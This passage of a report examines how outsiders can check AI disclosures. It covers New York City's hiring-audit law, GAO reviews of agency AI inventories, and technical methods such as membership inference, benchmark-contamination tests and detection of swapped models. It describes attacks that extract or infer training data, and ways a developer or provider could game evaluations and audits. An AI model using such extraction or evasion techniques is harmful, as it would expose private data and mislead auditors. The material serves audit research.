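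Confidentiality protects the public only if the regulator gets the full documents. According to California's complaint, OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". If that is accurate, OpenAI withheld from investigators the same kind of detail that companies ask to keep from competitors, and the state could not have checked the company's claims even in private.

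## What did auditors find when they checked disclosures against practice?

New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, has applied since July 2023, long enough for outsiders to compare what employers publish with what the law requires. Researchers have searched for the required documents, and state auditors have examined how the city enforces the law. Federal auditors have made similar checks on the lists that US government agencies keep of their own AI. All three groups found missing and incorrect information, and missing documents were often harder to interpret than incorrect ones.

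### What the hiring law covers

Under New York City's AI hiring law, an employer that uses covered software to assess candidates must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex and race. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. These duties fall on the employer, although most employers lease the software from a vendor such as Tarn.

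Two of Tarn's customers could therefore use the same version of ShortlistAid under different rules. A bank that treats the score as its main criterion needs an audit, while an insurer that gives the score no more weight than work experience doesn't need one. Someone who applies to both cannot see how much the score counts.

The auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups:

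impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

In the evaluator's rerun of Tarn's test, the rates were 76% for women and 82% for men, which would give women an impact ratio of 0.93. Under a long-standing American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum. The city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

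### Eighteen audit reports from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes what 155 Cornell University students found when they searched for the required documents at 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined job seeker might, and didn't submit applications. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to warehouse or restaurant jobs.

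The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had an audit report and 12 had a notice. The documents were in website footers, FAQs and downloadable files, often among privacy notices and diversity statements. Fewer than a third of the documents that students flagged as possible audit reports were actually audit reports.

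The researchers wrote to the employers afterwards, and two of the 26 that replied supplied audit reports the students had missed. At the same rate, the other 365 employers would have about 28 more. The real number is probably smaller, because companies with a report to show had more reason to reply. By September 2024, a crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies with posted audits, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

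### Why a missing notice may not be a violation

The study lists seven possible reasons for finding nothing, and they have different legal consequences. It therefore does not support the claim that 95% of employers ignored the law.

| What may have happened | Did the employer break the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no hiring software of this kind. | No |
| It uses such software but has decided that the law doesn't cover it. | Only if that decision is wrong |
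| It has never heard of the law. | Yes, if the law covers its software |
| It is still looking for an auditor. | Yes, if it is already using the software |
| It has an audit report and is keeping it private. | Yes, if it is using the software |
| It sends the notice to candidates by email or post. | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents where the students didn't find them. | Possibly, because the summary must be conspicuous |

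The paper calls this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can confirm that some employers comply but can't show that any of the others don't. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another used covered software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York City. The law had changed that employer's behavior, but its website would look the same as the website of an employer that was breaking the law.

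The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 267 employers use covered software, which nobody knows. The table below shows the rate under different assumptions about that number, supposing that every employer behind the 14 reports had a duty to publish.

| Share of employers using covered software | Employers with a duty to publish | Share of them that published |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 100% |
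| 10% | 27 | 52% |
| 25% | 67 | 21% |
| 50% | 134 | 10% |

Surveys suggest that AI is widespread in recruitment, but they include software that schedules interviews or summarises CVs, which the law may not cover. They may therefore be weak evidence against the first row. An evaluator should report only that 14 of 267 employers had published an audit.

### Were the published results too good?

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study doubted that hiring software is generally this fair. In their experience, many of the products on the market, if not most, fall below 0.8. Several also had clients who had paid for an audit of covered software and then decided not to post the audit.

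Employers have a financial reason to stay silent. By the paper's calculation, the city could fine an employer at most $547,500 a year for doing so, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a published ratio could cost far more. One employer had removed its report before the study began. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups. The employer may have stopped using the software, and it didn't answer the researchers' questions.

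The reports also left out a fifth of the ratios because the groups involved made up less than 2% of the data. The city allows this, since a ratio based on a handful of people can be far off by chance. But most of the missing ratios were for indigenous groups, whose members learn nothing from the audit about how the software treats them.

The 377 ratios of 0.8 or more are only weak evidence that hiring software in New York is fair, because the published figures would look much the same if employers with worse results had kept them private. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence doesn't prove employers hid bad results.

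### Same audits, different findings

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective".

The department found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. No one has yet confirmed the violations, and several may involve the same company.

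The state's auditors read the published audits more carefully than the city had, and so found more problems. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it did not use the workbook or consult the office for these companies. A regulator may report few violations because its reviews were poor, so an evaluator who relies on its figures should find out how it conducted those reviews.

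The department took the names of the 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had listed employers with published audits. Companies that had posted nothing were therefore left out, and publishing an audit made an employer more likely to be inspected. The Comptroller's staff tried to correct for this by searching federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for other companies that might be using covered software.

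The department has mostly waited for complaints and has received very few. The state's auditors tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. Applicants also can't complain if they don't know that software ranked them.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. But its hotline lost three-quarters of the test calls, so a lack of complaints is not much reassurance. *Null Compliance* had said the department had no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows such investigations and that the department rarely conducted them.

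Afterwards the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, to check that employers renew their audits each year, and to use interviews and software demonstrations where appropriate. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a way to find violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the state had found, though it may look at some of those violations. The department's promises are at level 1 on this reference's scale of evidence until its case files show that staff are carrying them out.

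### Governments' lists of their own AI

New York City also has trouble keeping track of the AI it uses. A state follow-up in 2026 found that the city still had no complete inventory and relied on its agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city answered that its latest annual report contained a record number of tools, but a record-long list can still be incomplete.

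An executive order in December 2020 required US federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI "use cases", the tasks for which they use AI or plan to. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, compared 20 agencies' inventories with the official instructions. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that 15 were incomplete or inaccurate. Some left out required facts, such as whether the AI was already in use. Two listed software that the agencies later decided was not AI.

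GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the same kind of mistake at the Department of Homeland Security. The department's inventory listed two uses of AI for cybersecurity, but officials told GAO that one of them wasn't AI. Two entries is a small sample, but the cause affected the whole inventory, because the department reviewed new entries without confirming that they involved AI. The department's inspector general also found 13 uses that the department had documented at least a year after the deadline, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*.

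GAO's most detailed check so far is of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which had 126 active AI uses in its internal inventory in June 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes problems with 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth had no status or stage of development listed.

Anyone with the inventory can see its blank fields, but not the uses that were left out altogether. To find those, GAO read other IRS documents and interviewed the officials responsible for tools that might belong on the list. The missing uses included some that the public would most want to know about: AI, including biometric technology, that the contractor ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities, and several tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online.

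The investigators explained that they knew the IRS had rules on AI but hadn't realised the rules covered tools from contractors. They also thought listing the tools might reveal too much to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested listing sensitive uses in general terms and keeping the details in a separate inventory.

Staff cuts had made the IRS's AI inventory less reliable. In early 2025 the agency suspended its quality reviews of inventory entries because the team responsible had lost staff, and officials said they preferred partial entries to none. That is sensible if the partial entries are completed later. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, and in February 2026 it published a new policy with more detail on contracted and sensitive AI. One group of investigators planned to add seven AI uses to the inventory.

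GAO and the IRS also disagreed about how to count entries in the agency's AI inventory. The IRS had one entry for a model it uses in three settings to help select tax returns for audit. GAO thought each setting needed its own entry because the risks differ, but the IRS replied that all three had a similar goal. This matters because an agency can shorten its inventory by combining entries without using any less AI.

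Even if an agency's internal inventory were complete, the public would not see all of it, because agencies may leave sensitive uses, some research and certain common commercial products off the public list. In December 2024 the IRS had 107 uses on its internal list and 49 on the public one. A taxpayer who doesn't find a tool on the public list can't tell whether the IRS doesn't use it, lawfully withheld it or forgot to list it.

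### An agency that said it had no AI

Officials at the Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, told GAO that they had "never had any AI use cases", MeriTalk reports. But the agency had used machine learning since at least 2021 to help screen applications for pandemic loans, and had mentioned its use of AI in press releases. It also had an internal inventory from 2024 that listed 21 uses, according to FedScoop.

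The SBA published its first inventory in March 2026. GAO found in a second report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that officials could not explain why it had taken so long and cited missing documentation and staff turnover. GAO recommended that the agency write down who is responsible for the inventory and keep records of its decisions. The agency agreed, and GAO listed the recommendation as open.

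In one respect, the SBA's denial was more useful than silence, because it was a definite statement that GAO could disprove using the agency's press releases. When an employer in New York posts nothing, there is no statement to disprove.

The government-wide inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that about half, 1,818, are in operation or on trial. Asked whether the rise came from better reporting or more AI, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop, "It’s probably both and also NASA." NASA's list had grown especially fast. Without an independent count of the AI in use, nobody can say how much of the increase is new AI and how much is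 existing AI reported for the first time.

Britain has the same difficulty. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has been mandatory for central government departments since 2024, and each record describes one algorithmic tool, including its purpose and how officials use it. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025. The number has risen since, but departments do not publish a list of every tool they use, so the public cannot work out what share of those tools have published records.

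### When GAO accepts that an agency has done the work

GAO follows up on its recommendations at least once a year, and its rules for doing so are one of the few written tests of what counts as "implemented". GAO (2009) describes three possible outcomes.

- **Open:** the agency has not acted but still might, is planning to act, or has done only part of the work.
- **Closed, implemented:** the agency has done everything GAO recommended, or has done something else that essentially achieves the same purpose.
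- **Closed, not implemented:** the agency has said it won't act, or circumstances have made the recommendation pointless.

GAO's staff may interview officials, read documents, search agency databases or get information from an inspector general. A senior executive and GAO's quality office then review any decision to record a recommendation as implemented.

GAO's follow-up to its 2023 report on AI inventories shows how strict such checks can be. The Environmental Protection Agency said in June 2024 that it had updated its inventory but didn't provide a copy, so GAO left the recommendation open. Homeland Security provided its inventory, but GAO found gaps in it and left that recommendation open too. The Department of Transportation provided evidence that it had reviewed its legal powers over AI and sent its plans to the White House budget office, and GAO closed the recommendation after assessing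 the documents. By July 2024, GAO had closed four of the 35 recommendations as implemented, none of them about the accuracy of an inventory.

That number is low, but the check came early, and agencies can take years to implement recommendations. By September 2009, according to GAO, the Defense Department had implemented 80% of the recommendations GAO made in 2001 but only 5% of those from 2008. Across government, agencies implement about 75% within four years, according to GAO's *Recommendations*. An evaluator who checks a new transparency rule after a few months should therefore expect mostly unfinished work, and should check again before concluding that anyone has refused. Some work does stay unfinished. In early 2026, two years after GAO told Homeland Security to verify its inventory entries, GAO's website still listed the recommendation as open.

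The second outcome is the most debatable, because it lets GAO accept an action that meets the intent of a recommendation without following its exact wording. This avoids punishing an agency for finding a better solution, but leaves more to GAO's judgement. In the 2023 report, GAO recommended that the White House budget office publish a roadmap for its AI guidance. The office disagreed, saying that a new executive order already contained a list of actions and deadlines. GAO assessed the order in July 2024 and closed the recommendation as implemented. The government rescinded the order in January 2025. GAO's decision was reasonable at the time, but it would have been wrong to cite it a year later as proof that the roadmap existed.

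### Labels that travel with the data

Errors can also spread from one document to the next. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audited the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets for training language models. A licence sets out what others may do with the data, such as whether they may use it commercially. The group traced each dataset back to its creators and compared their terms with the labels on popular hosting sites, including Hugging Face. It reported that the sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%.

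The group published the licences it had traced so that developers could look them up, and the sites may have corrected many labels since. The audit is still a reason to read model cards with caution, because a developer can honestly repeat a hosting site's mistake. Suppose a dataset's creator allowed only research use, but a hosting site lists it as "commercial use permitted" and a developer copies that label into its own documentation. A scorer would find the field filled in and consistent with the cited source, and would notice the mistake only by checking the creator's own terms. If the site had left the label blank, the developer would at least have known to ask about the terms.

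### Food labels as a model

Campaigners for AI disclosure often model it on nutrition labels because these are short, standard and familiar. Shen and colleagues studied how well American food labels work and found that enforcement had been poor. When the FDA tested random samples of food in 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content.

The figure covers only two vitamins and is more than 30 years old. It does not prove dishonesty, since both vitamins break down in storage and vary between batches of food. But food is far easier to check than AI, because an inspector can buy a tin in any supermarket and send it to a laboratory without the manufacturer's help. If labels were this unreliable when anyone could test the product, there is little reason to assume that descriptions of private training data are more accurate.

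The authorities' response was just as discouraging. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, both stopped checking random samples of labels. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Consumers can't sue under federal law. Competitors can, but they have their own interests. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola for exaggerating the amount of pomegranate in a drink while federal officials were investigating POM's own health claims.

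Shen and colleagues conclude that a disclosure law needs one clearly responsible agency, enough funding for that agency to do the work, and penalties proportional to the harm. They think California's training-data law fails on all three. It names no agency, and the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation.

Nearly all packaged food must carry a label, so a shopper who sees a packet without one can tell that something is wrong. Local Law 144 lacks this advantage, but New York could get some of it by requiring every large employer to file either a bias audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered software. An employer that filed neither would plainly be breaking the law. Some of the statements would be false, and the city would need to check a random sample against employers' software contracts and hiring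 records, but investigators would have a claim to disprove.

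## Which disclosures can outsiders check by technical means?

Outsiders can check a few AI disclosures without the developer's help by testing how the model behaves. To check most of the others, they need something that the developer controls.

### What each check needs

| What the checker needs | Disclosures that she can test | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The public model or product | Scores on public benchmarks, refusals of harmful requests, different treatment of similar inputs | Whether the company tested the version now on sale |
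| Deeper access to the model, such as word probabilities, weights or a copy without safeguards | Number of parameters, dangerous abilities and, less reliably, training on a particular dataset | Most facts about how the developer made the model |
| The training data | Size, languages, personal information, overlap with test questions, presence of a particular work | Whether this is all the data |
| Records that only the company holds | Consent, licences, data workers' pay, energy use, dates of internal tests | Whether the records are true and complete |

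A developer can move a disclosure up the table by making it easier to check. For example, anyone can count a model's parameters if the developer publishes its weights, but customers of a closed model have to trust the developer's figure. Claims in the bottom row are the hardest to test. Shen and colleagues expect that challenges to them may have to come from data workers or vendors who know the published account is wrong.

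Many of these checks are also better at disproving a disclosure than at confirming it. If a model with no web access recites an obscure person's address, that is strong evidence against its developer's claim that the training data held no personal information. Failing to extract an address does little to support the claim, because nobody can extract everything a model trained on.

### Two ways for a list of data to be wrong

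Suppose a developer lists ten sources of training data. It used eight of them, plus eight others that it left out. Precision is the share of the listed sources that the developer used, which is 8 of 10. Recall is the share of the sources it used that appear on the list, which is 8 of 16.

precision = 8 ÷ 10 = 80%

recall = 8 ÷ 16 = 50%

Padding lowers a list's precision and can make the list useless. If a developer named 1,000 sources, including all 16, its list would have perfect recall but a precision of 1.6%, and a photographer who found her agency on it would learn almost nothing. Food labels have had this problem. After American law required warnings about sesame, more products listed it, and Shen and colleagues point out that producers are less likely to be penalized for over-reporting than for under-reporting.

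Recall is harder to test because the evaluator doesn't know what to look for. She can check precision by investigating each of the ten listed sources, but to check recall she would have to test every source the developer might have used, including some she has never heard of. Finding one unlisted source would prove the list incomplete, but she can't prove it complete, however many other sources she rules out.

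Counting sources can also mislead, because sources differ in size. If a disclosure lists eight of sixteen sources, its recall is 50%. That figure overstates the omission if the eight listed sources supplied 97% of the text, and understates it if one of the missing eight was a copy of most of the web. An evaluator should therefore state whether she is counting sources, documents or words.

### Was this text in the training data?

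Membership inference tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and text from its training data tends to get higher probabilities than similar text it was not trained on. The tester turns these probabilities into a score and counts a text as training data if its score is above a set threshold. Many commercial services return only text, without the probabilities, so the tester may not be able to run the test.

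Researchers usually report accuracy as the AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public, so the right answers were known. The best methods averaged only 0.68. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other kinds of data. Results stopped improving between the models with 13 billion and 32 billion parameters.

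Some earlier studies reported higher figures because they compared old texts, which the model had trained on, with newer ones. A method could then succeed by recognising that the newer texts covered different topics. Shi and colleagues matched the two groups so closely that a classifier with no access to the model did no better than chance. When they deliberately mismatched the groups, AUCs changed by up to 0.42. A newspaper that compared its 2022 articles with its 2026 articles could, for the same reason, wrongly conclude that a developer had used its archive.

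More computing power helps only a little. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 small models on different samples of the same data to learn how each text's score changes when a model has trained on it. The AUC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions, though it reached about 0.8 for a model that went through its data ten times. Of the 1,000 texts the method ranked most likely to be training data, 287 were not. For many texts, the prediction could flip if the researchers changed the order of the training data. Their largest model had a billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the biggest commercial models.

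Training texts can be easier to detect after fine-tuning, which is extra training on a smaller and often private dataset. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports a method that identified 14.0% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other texts. The previous best method identified 1.8% of the training texts.

A flag from such a test is more reliable when a larger share of the tested texts were in the training data. Suppose the test worked equally well on Tarn's ShortlistAid, and 1,000 applicants tried it, half of whom had CVs in the training data. It would flag 70 of those 500 and perhaps one of the others, so a flag would be strong evidence. Now suppose an investigator ran it on 100,000 CVs from the web, of which Tarn had used 100. She would get 14 correct flags and about 100 false ones. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership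 Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes the same fall in reliability for a leading method once training data makes up a realistic share of the texts tested. In both Tarn cases, the test would miss 86% of the CVs that the company used, so an applicant whose CV wasn't flagged would have little evidence that Tarn hadn't used it.

Tests of whole datasets can do better because they combine many weak signals. They compare the dataset with similar text that the model has certainly not trained on, which is usually hard to find. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek et al., 2026) solves this problem for datasets that contain random strings, such as shortened web addresses or the codes that programmers use to identify files. For each real string, the researchers generated 127 fake ones by the same rule. Each real string can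 then be ranked against its fakes by the probability the model assigns to them. Across many strings, the real ones should be spread evenly through the rankings if the model has never trained on them, so if they cluster near the top, it probably has.

With 100 real strings per dataset, the method gave the right answer in all 31 checks on data that the models had trained on and all seven on data that they hadn't. But Rossi and colleagues tested only open models, and few novels or newspaper articles contain such strings. A model could also have learned a string from a copy posted outside the suspect dataset. A negative result is inconclusive, as the researchers acknowledge.

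Authors can prepare for such a test by hiding a unique random string, called a canary, in their work before publishing it. The method fails if the developer's filters remove the string, and it can't help with work that a model has already been trained on.

### Had the model seen the test questions?

Detecting benchmark questions in training data is a special case of the same problem, and the methods for doing so are not yet reliable. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 checks (60%) gave the right answer.

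The most successful method compares the suspect questions with similar ones that the model has not seen. In a trial on samples about the size of a benchmark, it got 28 of 32 checks right. But it can give false alarms if the two sets differ in style or difficulty, and an auditor rarely has a perfect match. Another method, which has a language model write the comparison text, got only 12 right, because a few thousand examples were too few to teach that model to write convincing imitations.

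The remaining method adds another question from the same benchmark before the one being tested. An example normally helps a model predict what comes next, so if the added question makes the model less confident, the model may already know the benchmark. This method gave a positive result in all 32 checks, 16 of them correctly. It seems to detect familiarity with a kind of question, so an auditor can't use it to determine whether the developer trained on the practice questions or the test questions.

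Rewording the questions makes detection even harder. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) points out that a dishonest developer could paraphrase the questions before training on them. A developer can also train on reworded questions by accident, by using another model's output or forum posts that discuss them.

Getting a model to recite the answers is much better evidence. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI tried this on a benchmark of real software bugs. It had GPT-5 question OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original programmer's fix or the exact wording of the task in some cases. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the task and the fix when given only the task's identifier.

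GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks, and people reviewed the published examples. Reciting a short or predictable line is weak evidence that a model trained on it. Shen and colleagues cite research in which models completed passages word for word without having trained on them. Reciting a programmer's odd comment is stronger evidence. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

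### Running the evaluation again

Developers seldom give enough detail for outsiders to check a published score on a public test, even though this looks like the easiest disclosure to check. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the results, the source left out at least one basic setting that a tester would need, such as the prompt format or the limit on answer length. Most pairs of model and benchmark (98.2%) had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

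Even if an outsider knows every setting, a second run may not match the first. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one benchmark with nothing changed between them. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The model acted differently each time, and the AI judge wrote new marking criteria for every run.

An evaluator can calculate how large a discrepancy must be to suggest an error. If the published score and her own each come from one run, the standard deviation of the difference is 5.4 × √2, or 7.6 points, and 95% of differences due to chance fall within about 15 points. If she averages ten runs, this range narrows only to about 11 points, because the published score still comes from one. The developer could narrow it much further by publishing the average of several runs. If the developer instead ran the test 23 times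 and published only the best result, repeating the test could not show that 76.8% was false.

That benchmark is unusually noisy, and results on tests with fixed answers vary much less. Comparing individual answers can also reveal errors that totals hide. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) compares local re-runs of three models on 14 benchmarks with the official records from HELM, a public collection of test results. On one benchmark, a model had scored zero in the official records because its recorded answers were blank, while the local run produced real answers and a low score. The published zero came from a fault in the testing, which readers could not have detected from the score alone.

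### Is this the documented model?

A model card doesn't help a customer who is getting a different model from the one it describes. The most obvious cases involve resellers, which offer famous models cheaply or in countries that the developers don't serve. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 187 research papers had relied on 17 such services. They tested 24 models sold by three of the services, using a fingerprinting method that sends chosen prompts and compares the replies with those of known models, and 11 failed. On a test of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

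They caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of a model's identity, not proof, and that a service may switch models after passing. A provider can also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The auditor runs her own copy of the advertised model and measures how improbable each of the provider's replies would be coming from that model. Honest providers use different settings, which shift these measurements for all replies together, so she first adjusts for the shift across the whole batch and then counts the replies that still look out of place.

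When a provider swapped the model 10% of the time, a test with 200 requests, costing under $0.16, detected it in at least 69% of simulated audits in 13 of 16 set-ups. The test wrongly flagged honest providers at most 7% of the time. It failed completely in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, running on the developer's own platform. The test might therefore miss a developer that quietly kept serving an old version.

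The auditor also needs the model's weights, so she can't use this test on GPT-6.2 or Claude. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider may recognise test prompts and send only those to the real model. Auditors should make their requests look like ordinary traffic.

### Checks that need the developer's help

Signed records are the simplest form of cooperation. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character in the file gives a different code. A developer can calculate the hash of a model file or dataset, sign it with a digital key and publish it. Anyone who later gets the file can confirm that it is the one the developer signed, and a public date shows that the file existed by then. If Tarn had put the hash of its model file in both the bias-test log and the release notice, an auditor could tell in seconds whether Tarn changed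 version 2.1 between testing and release.

The hash does not show that the file's contents are true, that Tarn trained on that dataset or that it trained on nothing else. A novelist also can't look for her book among published hashes, because a copy with one corrected comma would have a different hash.

A proof about training data would go further. The developer would publish a hash of its dataset before training, then prove mathematically that every training step used only data matching the hash. A zero-knowledge proof would let a verifier confirm this without seeing the data. Such a proof would address recall directly, because it would rule out unlisted sources in that training run.

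Data could still enter by other routes. The developer might have started from a model it had trained earlier on other data, or filled the dataset with text written by a model that had trained on pirated books. The proof also doesn't show whether the data was used with consent. Shen and colleagues discuss these techniques as directions for research, with efficiency among the unsolved problems. "Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think", which they cite, is about a related scheme in which a developer documents its training as evidence.

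Secure hardware can also provide evidence. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to read or alter. The chip calculates a hash of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer controls. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets people confirm remotely which program is running. A provider could use it to show which model is answering a customer. Tarn could run an auditor's bias test on its private CVs inside the sealed area, so that only the totals came out.

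The auditor would then know that her own test had produced the totals from the data Tarn supplied. She would still have to assume that the manufacturer had designed the chip well, that nobody had broken the seal, that the CVs were real, and that Tarn had not left out the awkward ones. A customer would also have to make sure that every request went to the sealed machine.

The oldest method is to let an auditor in. What she can establish depends on the type of access:

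- **Outputs only:** she can test behaviour, as any customer can, though perhaps with the safeguards off.
- **Probabilities or weights:** she can run membership tests, count parameters and retrain the model to look for hidden abilities.
- **Data and code:** she can search for particular works, measure what the data contains and read the programs that filtered it.
- **Records and staff:** she can check contracts, consent forms and pay, and ask why they disagree with the published account.

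Companies usually supervise this work, for example by having the auditor use a locked room or a computer that logs her searches. Finding a book in the data proves it is there, but an auditor who doesn't find it is relying on the company to have shown her everything, including datasets it has since deleted.

An auditor can use computing records to check roughly whether a developer has left out training data, because the amount of computing used in training indicates how much data the model processed. IBM's published figures for computing and data agree closely. If an auditor confirmed both from the original records, a very large omission would be unlikely. A small one could easily go unnoticed, and even 1% of IBM's 12 trillion tokens is 120 billion, or roughly a million novels. The check also fails if the developer trained on some data several times, unless the logs show how often.

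### Access against confidentiality

The case for wider access is strongest for detecting omissions. Outsiders with only a model can sometimes show that a developer used a particular data source, but not that the developer used no others. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests should supplement open records of where data came from but cannot replace them. Public access also lets people check for things they care about that a regulator's auditor may not think to look for.

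Companies answer that access can expose personal information, trade secrets and weights that a thief could copy. The danger to individuals is real, and Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that their own audit method could help an attacker locate or reconstruct private training data. Protecting privacy also makes membership inference less effective. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack* recommends standard techniques that stop a model from memorising its data. If Tarn used them, its applicants would be better protected from attackers but would find it harder to learn whether Tarn had used their CVs.

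Publishing a benchmark's questions lets anyone repeat the test, but the questions can then end up in training data. OpenAI now favours privately written tests for this reason. A score on a secret test is more likely to reflect real ability, but outsiders can't reproduce it. As a compromise, an independent body could keep the questions secret and run the test on each developer's model, provided the developer can't save the questions as they arrive.

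Trade secrets are as weak a reason to refuse a supervised auditor as to refuse a regulator, because an auditor can confirm that a dataset contains no medical records without revealing what it does contain. Sealed hardware could also limit what the auditor sees, by letting her search the files without reading them. But the public then has to trust the auditor or the hardware's manufacturer without seeing the evidence. That is usually better than trusting the developer alone, unless the developer pays the auditor and can replace her with a more lenient one the next year.

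## Does better documentation change what people do?

An auditor with enough access can establish that a disclosure is true, but a true disclosure may still not change what anyone does. Transparency scores are based on the assumption that more disclosure leads to better decisions. For that to happen, someone has to read and understand the document and choose differently because of it, and the developer has to change its conduct in response. Researchers have run experiments on how people read disclosures and make choices, but they know much less about how developers respond.

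### Do readers notice more?

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave 23 machine learning engineers a project with ethical problems built in. In the project, a jewellery chain wanted to recognise faces on its security cameras, first to identify repeat thieves and later to detect suspicious behaviour. Each engineer got 171 sample photographs, 89% of them apparently of white people and 71% of men, and spent about 25 minutes thinking aloud about whether and how to use them. Boyd also gave a datasheet to 11 of the engineers, chosen at random.

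Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem before anyone asked, compared with four of the 12 without one. Four of the seven first did so while reading the datasheet. The result is encouraging but weak, because if datasheets had no effect, random assignment would still produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 15% of the time. The datasheet mentioned that the photographs were skewed towards white men, so some engineers may simply have repeated what they read.

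Boyd interviewed everyone afterwards, and all eight remaining engineers without a datasheet then named a problem, five of them only when she asked directly about ethical or legal issues. A manager who asked that question might achieve as much as a datasheet, with much less effort. Boyd suggests asking it at irregular intervals, because people may soon answer a routine question with a habitual "no".

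Noticing a problem didn't always lead to a good solution. Two engineers considered digitally darkening white people's skin to make the data more diverse. One dropped the idea, but the other planned to automate it. All four engineers who considered finding a different dataset had datasheets, while the only one who considered stopping the project had no datasheet. A datasheet can also reassure people too easily. One engineer took its existence as a sign that some concerns had "obviously been aired", but then read it critically.

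For readers without technical training, presentation matters more. In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues showed 20 analysts an ordinary card for a model that labels sentences as positive or negative, then demonstrated a version that let them enter their own sentences and dispute the results. Eighteen found the interactive card easier to read and understand, though four complained of too much information. But everyone saw the ordinary card first, and the researchers didn't test what the analysts had learned from either card, so the analysts may have found the interactive one easier to read without understanding it better.

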